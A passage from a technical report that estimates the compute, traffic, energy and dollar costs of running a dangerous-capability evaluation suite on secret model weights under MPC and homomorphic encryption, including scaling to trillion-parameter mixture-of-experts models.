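An evaluator has to pay for the dealer's offline work as well as the online phase. Ma and colleagues report figures for both for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The last column adds the time to send the keys at 1 GB per second.

| Tokens in one pass | Online time | Time to generate keys | Size of keys | Time to send keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2 s | 4.3 s | 83 GB | 83 s |
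| 32 | 7.7 s | 5.1 s | 109 GB | 109 s |
| 64 | 10.6 s | 6.6 s | 160 GB | 160 s |

Sending the keys takes 13 to 15 times as long as the online phase. The servers then have to throw the keys away, because each key works only once.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent figure of 256 GB of keys for one LLaMA2-7B query on an older system of the same type. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' measurements of Sigma, the system that FuseFSS improves on, which would reach about 250 GB at 128 tokens.

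The three rows lie on straight lines, which makes it possible to estimate other sizes:

online seconds ≈ 4.7 + 0.092 × tokens

gigabytes of keys ≈ 57 + 1.6 × tokens

A pass for a single output token would take about 4.8 seconds and 59 GB of keys. In a batch of 64 attempts, each token would take 0.17 seconds and 2.5 GB of keys. The batch figures assume that 64 tokens from different attempts need as much time and key data as 64 tokens of one text, which is roughly right as long as the texts are short.

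The fixed 57 GB is close to the size of the model with each weight stored as an eight-byte number, so it is probably the material that hides the weights. If so, the dealer could prepare it once and the servers could reuse it for the whole suite, as PermLLM does, leaving 1.6 GB per token. FuseFSS doesn't do this because it treats all preparation as single-use. *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a related shortcut for BERT-base. The model's owner encrypts the weights once, and the other party stores the encrypted weights on disk and uses them for every query.

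Removing the dealer doesn't remove the cost. BOLT needs none, and when Ma and colleagues ran it on a BERT model with 128 tokens, it took about five to six minutes and moved 58 GB. FuseFSS took 1.1 seconds online for BERT-base at that length, plus 1.1 seconds to generate 13.7 GB of keys. (BOLT ran on processors and FuseFSS on GPUs, so part of the gap comes from the hardware.)

### The reference suite at 3 and at 200 seconds per token

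A session is one group of servers working on one request. Without batching, the output tokens of the reference suite take this long:

| Part | Session-hours at 3 s | Session-hours at 200 s | One attempt at 3 s | One attempt at 200 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 4 | 280 | 3 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Long answers | 33,000 | 2.2 million | 3.3 hours | 9.3 days |
| Agent tasks | 83,000 | 5.6 million | 6.9 days | 463 days |
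| Whole suite | 117,000 | 7.8 million | | |

Each session occupies several GPUs or servers. PermLLM used a server with three GPUs, apparently one for each party and one for the helper, so the suite would take about 350,000 GPU-hours. PUMA used three large servers without GPUs, so the suite would take 23 million server-hours. At 3 seconds, an evaluator with a one-week deadline needs about 700 sessions running at once, and the agent tasks barely finish in time, even without counting time for prompts and tools. At 200 seconds, the long answers could finish in two weeks with enough machines, but the agent tasks could not finish in that time with any number of machines.

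To run the suite, the servers would send about 2.8 petabytes at PermLLM's 20 MB per output token, or about 250 petabytes at PUMA's 1.8 GB per token. An ordinary run sends about 17 GB.

Batching could reduce the session-hours considerably, though Zheng and colleagues did not test it. Most of PermLLM's 3 seconds is spent waiting for messages, and a batch would share that wait. Batching would not reduce the amount of data sent, however, and 20 MB takes 0.16 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. On that link the whole suite would take at least about 6,200 session-hours, even if computation took no time.

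For FuseFSS in batches of 64, the straight lines above give an estimate that includes the prompts:

| For all 246.5 million tokens | Amount |
|---|---|
| Online phase | 11,400 session-hours, or 22,700 GPU-hours |
| Generating keys | 7,000 hours of the dealer's machines |
| Keys sent | 616 petabytes |
| Sending them at 1 GB per second | 171,000 hours |

With one such link per session, the servers would spend more than 90% of their time waiting for keys. Reusing the material that hides the weights would reduce the keys to about 390 petabytes, but sending them would still take almost ten times as long as the online phase.

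These estimates all come from tests with short texts, so they are too low for the agent tasks. For every new token, the model computes an attention score against each earlier token, in every attention head of every layer, and the servers have to protect each score. PermLLM sends about 12 bytes per value that it shuffles. ChatGLM-6B has 28 layers with 32 heads each, so for each new token the servers send about 11 KB per earlier token. At the reference suite's average transcript of 200,000 tokens, each new token requires 2.1 GB, which takes 17 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. One agent attempt would take about 46 days instead of seven.

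FuseFSS sends more per attention score. Its traffic on BERT-base rises from 5.6 MB per token for 32-token texts to 12.4 MB for 512-token texts, or almost 100 bytes for each additional score. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so at 200,000 tokens of transcript each server would send about 20 GB for every output token. Nobody has tested either system near this length, and these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the full agent tasks look infeasible.

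The KV cache is easy to keep between turns because each server just stores its share. But the shares take eight bytes per number instead of the original two, so the cache of a model like Qwen3-8B grows to 236 GB on each server by the end of an agent attempt.

The short questions are much more promising. Each has 300 prompt tokens, which the servers can process in one pass. On the FuseFSS lines, one question takes about 32 seconds online and 540 GB of keys, and all 5,000 take 45 session-hours and 2.7 petabytes. Sending the keys at 1 GB per second takes another 750 hours, so ten pairs of servers, each with its own link, would finish in a little over three days. Attention would add somewhat to this, since 300 tokens is much longer than the 64 used in the test.

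### The surcharge for protection against cheating

A semi-honest protocol assumes that nobody alters a message. This is a strong assumption for a dangerous-capability evaluation, particularly if the developer runs one of the servers. In the multiplication example, a server could add 5 to its share of the result, which would change the answer from 21 to 26. Neither the other server nor the evaluator would notice. A developer could use such errors to make a capable model fail.

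The usual defence is to give every secret value a tag, which is the value multiplied by a secret key that no single server has. The servers also hold the tag in shares and carry it through the calculation. A server that adds 5 to a value would have to add 5 times the key to the tag to pass the check. Without the key it can't do this, so the check fails and the run stops.

The tags add computation and make the keys larger. Xue and colleagues estimate the surcharge for BERT-base with 128 tokens on a local network:

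| Set-up | Semi-honest | Protected against cheating | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer sends keys: data | 17.1 GB | 37.6 GB | 2.2 times |
| Dealer sends keys: total time | 18.8 s | 43.9 s | 2.3 times |
| Trusted chip module makes keys: total time | 1.42 s | 3.83 s | 2.7 times |

Across the four models, the overhead with the trusted module ranges from 2.5 to 3.5 times. These figures are less certain than the measurements above because they come from a performance model calibrated on an earlier design, not from a finished chip. If the 2.2-fold increase in data also applies to FuseFSS, the batched suite needs about 1,350 petabytes of keys instead of 616.

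The module, a small protected circuit beside each server's GPU, removes almost all of the key traffic by generating the keys locally. But the modules have access to the inputs, so the two sides are again relying on hardware to keep those inputs secret. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that, inside such a module, function secret sharing adds no formal secrecy over doing the calculation there directly. An evaluator who is willing to trust the hardware could therefore use an enclave, which is far cheaper, while one who chose MPC to avoid that trust needs the version with a dealer.

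This kind of protection detects cheating but doesn't prevent a server from stopping the run. After an interruption, the servers can't reuse the keys for the unfinished step, so the dealer has to generate and send new ones. For a 64-token pass of the 8-billion-parameter model, that means sending at least another 160 GB.

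## What the suite costs under homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) needs no dealer and very few messages, because the developer's machine does the whole computation on encrypted data, but the computation is slow. For a model of 8 billion parameters, published systems take from 20 seconds to nine minutes to process a 128-token prompt, depending on the method and the number of GPUs. Each output token then takes from 97 seconds to almost ten minutes. Even at 97 seconds per token, one agent attempt from the reference suite would take 225 days.

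### What each side holds

The evaluator holds the only decryption key, and the developer computes with unencrypted weights. This saves a lot of work, because multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers. Only a few steps need to multiply two encrypted numbers, mainly attention, where the model compares tokens of the encrypted text with each other.

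The evaluator's machine has to stay reachable for the whole run because it decrypts the scores for every token. Each token takes minutes, so a network delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. The two machines can therefore be on different continents, unlike MPC servers.

Published timings may cover slightly less than a fully protected run. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator turns each token into a list of numbers before encrypting it. This requires the model's embedding table, which holds about half a billion of Llama-3-8B's weights. Sharing the table is harmless in that setting because all the weights are treated as public. A developer that wanted to keep the table secret would have to do the lookup under encryption, which adds work. The paper's timing covers the model's 32 layers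 but apparently not the last step, which uses another table of the same size to score every possible next token.

### Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext

The systems discussed here use CKKS, an encryption scheme designed for approximate arithmetic. At the usual settings, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in separate slots. The machine can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, but it can't pick out a single slot. It can also rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every number by the same number of slots.

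Even a simple weighted sum therefore takes several steps. In this example with four slots, the encrypted numbers are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the weights are 2, 5, 1 and 3:

| Step | Contents of the slots |
|---|---|
| Encrypted numbers | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Multiply by the weights | 6, 5, 4, 6 |
| Rotate by two slots and add | 10, 11, 10, 11 |
| Rotate by one slot and add | 21, 21, 21, 21 |

Rotations take a lot of compute, so much of the research is about arranging the numbers so that the computation needs fewer rotations. A prompt is fairly easy to arrange. Llama-3-8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so 128 tokens fill exactly 16 ciphertexts.

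Decode is harder because a single token fills only an eighth of a ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the remaining slots with copies of the same token, so that each multiplication covers eight strips of the weight matrix at once. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 512 multiplications instead of 4,096. It takes 52 rotations, compared with 375 for an older method that pads the empty slots with zeros.

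### Replacing softmax with additions and multiplications

A computation that uses only additions and multiplications is a polynomial. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, isn't one because it needs exponentials and a division. The model's activation function and the step that rescales values between layers aren't polynomials either. The developer has to replace each of these with a polynomial that approximates it closely enough over the range of expected inputs. A wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial, which takes more multiplications.

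Several systems keep the range narrow by shrinking the attention scores before softmax and undoing the shrinking afterwards. If the scores are 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the scores to 1 and 0 gives 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring these gives 0.53 and 0.07, and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives 0.88 and 0.12 again. The machine can halve the scores several times, as long as it squares and divides the same number of times afterwards. Each division still needs its own polynomial, but over an easier range.

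Fan and colleagues find the ranges by running the model on ordinary text and widening the largest observed range by a factor of 1.2. They note that some inputs may still fall outside. Outside its range, a polynomial can be very inaccurate, and the developer wouldn't notice because the values are encrypted. The risk is greater for a dangerous-capability suite, since exploit code and genetic sequences differ greatly from Wikipedia articles. An evaluator should give the developer non-secret items similar to the test items, so that the ranges can be measured on those too.

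Good substitutes do little harm within range. In the Cachemir tests, Llama-3-8B scored 71.57% on a set of paraphrase questions with the substitutes and 71.32% without them. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Cachemir's substitutes raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity by an average of 1.4%, ROSETTA's by 1.6%, and those of PEGASUS, an older system, by 30%. For another 8-billion-parameter model, PEGASUS's substitutes raised it by 158%. The perplexity tests used unencrypted models, and they don't show how the substitutes affect answers thousands of tokens long.

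### Bootstrapping

At Cachemir's settings, a ciphertext can go through 13 multiplications in a row before the machine has to refresh it by bootstrapping, and one layer of the model needs far more than that. Bootstrapping is itself an encrypted computation 15 multiplications deep.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a single bootstrap to 14.5 milliseconds on one B200, or 34.2 milliseconds on the older A100. But its version of Llama-3-8B needs 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt. On one B200, these take about 85 seconds, roughly a third of the total time.

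The timing of each refresh also affects computing time. A ciphertext is largest just after a refresh and shrinks as its remaining multiplications run out. On an ordinary processor, Cachemir's product of one token and a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix took 4.31 seconds with 13 multiplications left and 0.61 seconds with one left. The software therefore does the big matrix products just before a refresh where possible.

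### What a prompt costs

Three systems from 2026 have processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. One is Themis, by Fan and colleagues. The third is from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also quotes results from an earlier system called Sylph. The last two columns of the table show each running time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| System | GPU | Seconds on one GPU | Seconds on eight | GPU-seconds on one | GPU-seconds on eight |
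|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | B200 | 241 | 43 | 241 | 344 |
| Cerium | H100 | 370 | 62 | 370 | 496 |
| Themis | H100 | 366 | – | 366 | – |
| TurboFHE | H100 | 94.5 | 25.3 | 94.5 | 202 |
| TurboFHE | RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 | 21.6 | 85.3 | 173 |
| Sylph | RTX PRO 6000 | 116 | 20 | 116 | 160 |

The same prompt takes 0.02 seconds unencrypted on one B200, so Cerium's single-GPU run is about 12,000 times slower.

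The fastest setup is not the cheapest. Sylph's 20 seconds on eight cards uses 160 GPU-seconds, while TurboFHE on a single card of the same type uses 85. As in an ordinary run, splitting one request among GPUs raises the bill, so the developer would do better to give each GPU a prompt of its own. (There are exceptions. Cerium used 368 GPU-seconds on four H100s, no more than on one.)

Most of TurboFHE's advantage comes from how it arranges the calculation, an arrangement that You and colleagues rebuilt from the Sylph paper. When they used Cerium's arrangement instead, one H100 took 10.6 seconds per layer in either system, or about 340 seconds for all 32 layers. Better algorithms have already made these calculations much faster. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that a system called NEXUS would have needed 3.7 hours for this prompt on four A100s, while TurboFHE takes 59 seconds on four A100s.

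The weights also take up a lot of memory, even though they stay unencrypted. To multiply weights by a ciphertext, the machine must first encode them in the same format, with many values repeated to fill the slots. For Llama-3-8B, this turns 16 GB of weights into 112 TB. Cerium stores the repeated values only once, which reduces the total to 982 GB. That still doesn't fit on the GPUs, so Cerium keeps the weights in the server's main memory and fetches each layer's weights shortly before they are needed.

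The alternative is to encode the weights again during every run. When Fan and colleagues tried this with an older layout, encoding took 28 of the 44 seconds needed for one layer's matrix products. Themis reduces the repetition and fits in 59 GB of GPU memory.

### What an output token costs

Cachemir takes 97 seconds per output token on one A100, for a text that starts with 64 prompt tokens and grows to 512. Yu and colleagues estimated this figure by timing the parts of one layer separately and adding them up, rather than timing a complete run. Bootstrapping accounts for 59% of that time, and processing the prompt, spread over the output tokens, accounts for another 13%.

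Processing the prompt takes about 85 seconds for each of the 448 output tokens, almost as long as generating the output does. TurboFHE processes a prompt token in 1.2 seconds on the same type of GPU. Cachemir's slow prefill method leaves the keys and values in the arrangement that its decode step needs, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't optimal. A developer would want to combine TurboFHE's prefill with Cachemir's decode, but somebody would first have to work out how to convert TurboFHE's arrangement into Cachemir's.

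ROSETTA is newer and reports longer times. Each output token takes 5.2 minutes at 512 tokens of text, 5.4 minutes at about 2,000 and 6.8 minutes at about 8,000, also on one A100 and excluding the time to process the prompt. It improves on Cachemir by adding a second encryption scheme, TFHE, which holds one number per ciphertext and can look up a function's value in a table. CKKS wastes computation on the division in softmax, for example, because each attention head has only one number to divide by. Yu and colleagues use TFHE for such steps and CKKS for the rest.

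ROSETTA reports running 1.6 times as fast as Cachemir, but in that comparison Cachemir takes 8.2 minutes per token instead of 97 seconds. Both papers used an A100 with 80 GB of memory and largely the same encryption settings. Both also report that Cachemir takes 4.25 hours per token without a GPU, although the ROSETTA tests used a much smaller processor. Part of the gap could be the time to move the encoded weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes, onto the 80 GB card. Until someone explains the difference, 97 seconds per token is an optimistic estimate and five minutes is a more cautious one.

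### The reference suite

The short questions, with one output token each, need only prefill. If prefill time grows in proportion to length, a 300-token question takes 221 seconds on one H100 at TurboFHE's speed. If the developer has to pad the question to three blocks of 128 tokens, it takes 284 seconds. The full set of 5,000 questions then takes between 308 and 394 GPU-hours. Attention's compute grows faster than the length of the text, so the higher figure is probably safer.

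The other two parts depend almost entirely on decode:

| Part | Basis | GPU-hours | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | TurboFHE, one H100 | 300–400 | about 4 minutes |
| Long answers | Cachemir, 97 seconds per token | 1.1 million | 4.5 days |
| Long answers | ROSETTA at 2,000 tokens, 5.4 minutes per token | 3.6 million | 15 days |
| Agent tasks | Cachemir, 97 seconds per token | 2.7 million | 225 days |
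| Agent tasks | ROSETTA at 8,000 tokens, 6.8 minutes per token | 11 million | 2.6 years |

The short questions are feasible. Sixteen H100s would finish them in about a day, and the evaluator would send well under a terabyte of ciphertexts, compared with 2.7 petabytes of keys for the same questions under MPC.

The developer could finish the long answers within a week only at Cachemir's speed, and would need about 10,000 A100s, one for each answer. At ROSETTA's speed, a long answer would take more than a week on a single GPU, so adding GPUs could not meet the deadline unless each answer was split across several.

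For the agent tasks, even the higher figures are too low, because the transcripts average 200,000 tokens. Between 512 and 8,000 tokens of text, ROSETTA's time per output token rises by about 0.013 seconds for each additional token. If that rate held, an output token at the average transcript length would take around 47 minutes, one attempt would take 18 years, and the agent tasks as a whole would take about 80 million GPU-hours. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the measurements, so they show only the rough scale.

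These figures also exclude the agents' prompts. At TurboFHE's speed, the 100 million prompt tokens would add about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which hardly matters here. With Cachemir's own method, they would add about 2.4 million GPU-hours on A100s.

#### Memory and network traffic

Cachemir's encrypted KV cache takes up 17 GB for 1,024 tokens. At the end of an agent attempt, with 400,000 tokens in the cache, it would take up about 6.6 TB. That is more than 100 times the size of an ordinary cache and more than three times the main memory of the servers that Jayashankar and colleagues used. If all 500 attempts ran at once, their caches would take up about 1.7 PB on average.

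Llama-3-8B lets several attention heads share the same keys and values, but Cachemir's packing appears to store a separate copy for every head. Storing one copy per group of heads might take only a quarter of the space. Keeping the cache between turns is simple, though slow. The cache is already encrypted, so the developer can leave it on an ordinary disk while a tool runs.

The papers don't report network traffic for a long answer, but ciphertext size gives a rough figure. Cachemir's packing divides those 17 GB among 8,192 ciphertexts, so each is about 2 MB. For every output token, the evaluator sends one ciphertext and gets back four, which is enough to hold the scores for Llama 3's roughly 128,000 possible tokens. That is about 10 MB per token, or 1.5 petabytes for the whole suite. If the developer were willing to give the evaluator the final scoring table, the developer could return one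 ciphertext instead of four, and the total would fall to about 0.6 petabytes. The keys that let the developer rotate and multiply ciphertexts add another 10 to 50 GB, which the evaluator sends once.

### Why bulk work widens the gap

An H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model without encryption takes about 0.007 seconds per output token when it handles one request at a time. Cachemir's 97 seconds is about 13,500 times as long. When the H100 handles many requests together, it uses only 0.00006 seconds of GPU time per token, so Cachemir uses 1.7 million times as much. The long answers, which would take 1.1 million GPU-hours under encryption, need less than one GPU-hour without it.

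The difference comes from batching, which lets ordinary requests share each reading of the weights. Under FHE, the GPU spends most of its time multiplying, rotating and refreshing ciphertexts. Each request has its own ciphertexts, so sharing the weights saves only a small part of the work.

The developer can recover some of this by putting several requests into the same ciphertext, provided they are all encrypted under one key. The questions in a suite can share a key because they all come from one evaluator, unlike the requests to a chat service with many customers. Eight tokens, each from a different answer, fit into the 32,768 slots, and one bootstrap refreshes them all.

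The saving would be much less than eightfold, though, because Cachemir already uses the spare slots to speed up its matrix products. If eight requests shared every bootstrap and nothing else changed, the average time per token would fall from 97 to about 47 seconds. That would roughly halve the GPU-hours for the long answers, to 520,000, but each answer would still take 4.5 days. Even this is optimistic, because some ciphertexts are already full. With 32 attention heads, the scores for 1,024 tokens of text fill every slot in one.

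MOAI, an earlier system, combines requests in this way. Yu and colleagues object that it handles texts of different lengths poorly and needs more memory for the encoded weights as the number of requests grows. The first problem is less serious for a suite, because the developer could group answers of similar length. Jayashankar and colleagues list batching encrypted requests as future work and also expect memory to be the obstacle.

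### Leaving part of the prompt unencrypted

Much of a typical prompt isn't secret. An evaluator may put the same instructions before every question, and the developer can process those at ordinary speed and reuse the resulting attention keys and values for the whole suite. TurboFHE's test puts two public tokens before the 128 private ones, but for a different reason. The first tokens of a text tend to produce extreme values inside the model, and Fan and colleagues explain that a fixed public opening keeps those values out of the encrypted part, which allows shorter polynomials.

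The public text has to come first because attention keys and values depend on earlier text. Anything that follows a secret question needs encryption too, even if the words themselves are harmless.

If 100 of the 300 tokens in each short question were shared instructions, the developer would have to process only 200 under encryption. That would reduce the estimate from 308 to about 205 GPU-hours, or from 394 to 263 with padding. The actual reduction would be slightly smaller because the encrypted tokens still have to attend to the public ones.

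Leaving public text unencrypted saves almost no compute for the long answers. At TurboFHE's speed, the prompts for these answers take about 1,000 GPU-hours, while the output takes over a million. The output has to stay encrypted because an answer usually reveals the question. The same applies to the agent tasks.

### More GPUs per token, and purpose-built chips

The developer can shorten a single attempt by splitting the work for each token among several GPUs. Eight B200s finish a bootstrap in 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 34.2 on one A100. If the rest of Cachemir's decode step sped up equally, a token would take about 21 seconds. A long answer would then take one day and an agent attempt 49 days. But each token would use about 170 GPU-seconds across the eight B200s, compared with 97 on the single A100.

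Researchers have also designed chips specifically for FHE. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200s with three such designs on smaller tasks. The GPUs matched one design, CraterLake, and came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK and 4.4 of Cinnamon, which combines several chips. The figures for all three designs come from simulations.

If Cinnamon's advantage carried over to decode, the 21 seconds per token would fall to about 5. A long answer would then take five or six hours. An agent attempt would take 11 days, short enough for a four-week deadline but not a one-week one. These estimates start from Cachemir's 97 seconds, which is based on short texts. If we started from ROSETTA's time at 8,000 tokens instead, the same two speedups would give about 20 seconds per token and 47 days per attempt.

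The chip designs would also have to change before they could run Llama-3-8B. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, these chips follow a schedule fixed in advance and can't fetch data from a server's main memory during a run. The model's 982 GB of encoded weights are too large for them.

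## The three options compared for a frontier-size model

For a model of about 8 billion parameters, the machine costs for the long answers in the reference suite are about $12 in an enclave, $440,000 under MPC and at least $4.3 million under FHE. The enclave remains the cheapest under any plausible change in speed, price or text length. MPC and FHE are closer in cost, and which is cheaper depends on the part of the suite, the protocol and the price of network traffic.

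### Hours, dollars, energy and waiting time

The table below assumes that each GPU-hour costs $4 and uses 1.19 kilowatt-hours (700 watts times the data-centre factor of 1.7), and that each gigabyte sent between parties costs $0.05. The GPU figures are for an H100. The fastest FHE decode ran on the older A100, which is probably cheaper to rent, so the FHE costs may be somewhat too high. Each cell gives GPU-hours, dollars, megawatt-hours and the longest chain, excluding staff time and waits for tools.

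Nobody has run this suite, so none of the cells is a direct measurement. Figures marked S are scaled up from a measured speed. Figures marked A are too, but they also depend on an assumption about how a system would behave on texts far longer than anyone has tested. All the dollar figures also depend on the assumed prices.

| Part | Enclave | MPC | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | under 0.1 GPU-hours; under $1; under 0.001 MWh; under 1 second (S) | 90–1,600 GPU-hours; $135,000–141,000; 0.1–1.9 MWh; 10 minutes (S) | 300–400 GPU-hours; $1,200–1,600; 0.4–0.5 MWh; 4–5 minutes (S) |
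| Long answers | 3 GPU-hours; $12; 0.004 MWh; 2–3 minutes (S) | 100,000 GPU-hours; $440,000; 119 MWh; 3.3 hours (S) | 1.1–3.6 million GPU-hours; $4.3–14 million; 1,300–4,300 MWh; 4.5–15 days (S) |
| Agent tasks | 580 GPU-hours; $2,300; 0.7 MWh; 2 hours (A) | 250,000 (S) to 1.7 million (A) GPU-hours; $1.1–17 million; 300–2,000 MWh; 7–46 days | 2.7 million (S) to 80 million (A) GPU-hours; $11–320 million; 3,200–95,000 MWh; 225 days to 18 years |

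The MPC figure for long answers shows how the conversion works. It uses PermLLM's 3 seconds per output token on three GPUs, with 20 MB of traffic per token:

- Session time: 40 million tokens × 3 seconds ÷ 3,600 = 33,300 hours
- GPU time: 33,300 × 3 GPUs = 100,000 GPU-hours
- Rental: 100,000 × $4 = $400,000
- Network: 40 million × 0.02 GB × $0.05 = $40,000
- Energy: 100,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 1.7 = 119,000 kilowatt-hours, or 119 MWh
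- Longest chain: 4,000 tokens × 3 seconds = 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours

This leaves out the prompts and the extra traffic for attention over earlier tokens, which together would add about $60,000 in network charges.

Electricity makes up only about 6% of the rental price, so the energy column is mainly useful to someone who owns the machines or wants to know whether a site has enough power.

For the short questions, FHE costs about a hundredth as much as MPC. The MPC estimate uses FuseFSS, the system with the best measurements for a prompt of this kind, and nearly all of the cost is for sending 2.7 petabytes of single-use keys. GPU time would cost $360 if the keys were already in place, or about $6,400 if the GPUs sat idle while the keys arrived.

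The estimate for long answers is lower for MPC only because it uses PermLLM, which reveals shuffled intermediate values to the evaluator. With FuseFSS in batches of 64, the keys for this part would total about 112 petabytes and cost $5.6 million to send. PUMA, at 200 seconds per token on three servers, would cost about $30 million, including traffic, if each server cost $4 per hour. If the developer rejects PermLLM's shuffling, FHE at its fastest reported speed would therefore probably be somewhat cheaper than MPC, but each answer would take much longer than it would using FuseFSS with keys delivered in advance.

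### From 8 billion parameters to a trillion

The developers of the best-known closed models do not publish their sizes, so the scaling has to start from a model with a disclosed size, such as Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives a range of 49 to 52 billion active parameters. Mistral Large 4 serves only as a stand-in for a closed model of similar size, because anyone can download its weights and there is no secret to protect.

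The gap between the two numbers comes from a design called mixture of experts. Part of each layer is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, this model has 128 experts and uses four at each step, plus one shared expert that always runs.

These figures give an estimate of each expert's size. If the shared expert is the same size as the others, then 129 experts and the rest of the model have 1,050 billion parameters, and five experts and the rest of the model have 52 billion. The difference is 124 experts with 998 billion parameters, so each expert has about 8 billion parameters across all layers, as many as the whole model used in the estimates so far.

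Compared with that 8-billion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4 has about 6 times as many active parameters (6.5 with Mistral's own figure) and about 131 times as many in total. If costs grew in proportion to parameters, the lower estimates for MPC and FHE would become:

| Part and technique | 8 billion parameters | Active experts only, × 6.5 | All experts, × 131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, MPC | $135,000; 10 minutes | $0.9 million; 1 hour | $18 million; 21 hours |
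| Short questions, FHE | $1,200–1,600; 4–5 minutes | $8,000–10,000; half an hour | $160,000–210,000; 8–10 hours |
| Long answers, MPC | $440,000; 3.3 hours | $2.9 million; 22 hours | $58 million; 18 days |
| Long answers, FHE | $4.3 million; 4.5 days | $28 million; 29 days | $570 million; 1.6 years |
| Agent tasks, MPC | $1.1 million; 7 days | $7 million; 45 days | $140 million; 2.5 years |
| Agent tasks, FHE | $11 million; 225 days | $70 million; 4 years | $1.4 billion; 81 years |

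All the figures in the last two columns are scaled, so they hold only if a system built for a small model would also work at this size. The agent tasks would miss a four-week deadline even in the middle column. The short questions are feasible under FHE even with every expert running, since about 300 GPUs would finish them in a week.

Other large open models have a similar gap between total and active parameters. Tom's Hardware lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3, 1.6 trillion and 49 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 320 billion and 18 billion for GLM-5.3-Flash. These totals are about 18 to 33 times the active counts, compared with about 20 times for Mistral Large 4.

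### Hiding which experts run

The choice of experts depends on the text, so anyone who can see which experts run learns something about the question. Inside an enclave, the router works on unencrypted numbers and the GPU runs only the experts the router picks. Under FHE, the router's choice is encrypted, so the developer's machine can't tell which experts to run. The simplest solution is to run all 128 experts and multiply the unwanted results by an encrypted zero. MPC servers can do the same with shares. For one token, this means running 129 experts instead of five, or 26 times the expert work.

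CryptoMoE, an MPC framework from 2025, hides each expert's load by giving every expert the same number of tokens. This takes less computation than having every expert process every token, and it works best when the servers process many tokens together, as they would for an evaluation suite. In a batch of 128 tokens, each sent to four experts, the average expert receives four tokens. If each expert has room for eight, the servers do twice the necessary work, compared with 32 times if every expert processed every token.

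The drawback is that a popular expert may fill up, so some tokens skip an expert the router chose for them. The evaluator is then testing a slightly different model from the one that will be released. A fixed allocation also saves nothing for a single token, because each expert needs room for at least one token.

*SecMoE* (2026) instead uses a two-party protocol called "select-then-compute". The parties select the chosen expert's weights without revealing which expert it is, then run only that expert. This avoids computing the other experts' activation functions, which are slow under MPC. But the selection presumably still has to process every expert's weights, because skipping some would reveal the choice. For a trillion-parameter model, that could be a lot of work per token.

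*CipherGenome* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption on a 15.1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for genomes. Outside servers compute the experts' matrix products on encrypted data, and the user does the rest of the computation. The user's choice of experts could still reveal something about the input, so the system pads the requests in each layer, which cuts the leakage to near chance. Together, the padding, compression and more compact experts also made the system 3.54 times faster and reduced its traffic 6.8-fold.

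That system assumes public weights. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator would take the user's role and would need the router and the attention layers, which the developer wants to keep secret. The padding idea might still carry over to MPC, but there seems to be no published way for a developer with secret weights to avoid running all the experts under FHE. For now, 6.5 times is an optimistic factor for MPC and closer to a theoretical minimum for FHE.

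### Why parameter count is a rough guide

Measurements on smaller models show how far costs can depart from the parameter count. Jayashankar and colleagues ran both BERT-Base, with about 0.11 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B under FHE on the same GPUs, with 128 tokens each:

| | BERT-Base | Llama-3-8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.11 billion | 8 billion | 73 |
| Bootstraps | 997 | 5,890 | 5.9 |
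| Time on one B200 | 28.3 s | 241 s | 8.5 |
| Time on eight B200s | 8.8 s | 43 s | 4.9 |
| Encoded weights | 16.6 GB | 982 GB | 59 |

The larger model has 73 times the parameters but takes only 8.5 times as long, which is close to the square root of 73. A weight matrix grows with the square of the model's width, while the number of values passed between layers grows only in proportion to the width. Bootstrapping refreshes those values, so the work it requires grows with the width and the number of layers. The pattern is similar under MPC, where extending FuseFSS's measurements to 128 tokens gives about 16 seconds for LLaMA-3.1-8B, or 15 times the figure for BERT-Base.

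If the square-root pattern continued, a model with 131 times the parameters would take only about 11 times as long. The pattern is based on only two models, so it may not hold in general. It also applies to models that grow wider and deeper, whereas Mistral Large 4 gets most of its size from extra experts. Each expert produces its own intermediate values, which need their own activation functions and refreshes, so running 129 experts instead of five multiplies the slow steps as well as the weights. A conventional trillion-parameter model could therefore be much cheaper to run under FHE than a mixture-of-experts model of the same size with all its experts running.

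The number of message rounds under MPC depends mostly on the number of layers, so a model with 96 layers needs about three times as many rounds as one with 32, however wide the layers are. Running all the experts adds few rounds, because the servers can send the messages for every expert in a layer together. Since most of PermLLM's running time is spent waiting for messages, its 3 seconds per token would probably increase by a factor of less than 131. The traffic and the computation would still grow with the number of experts.

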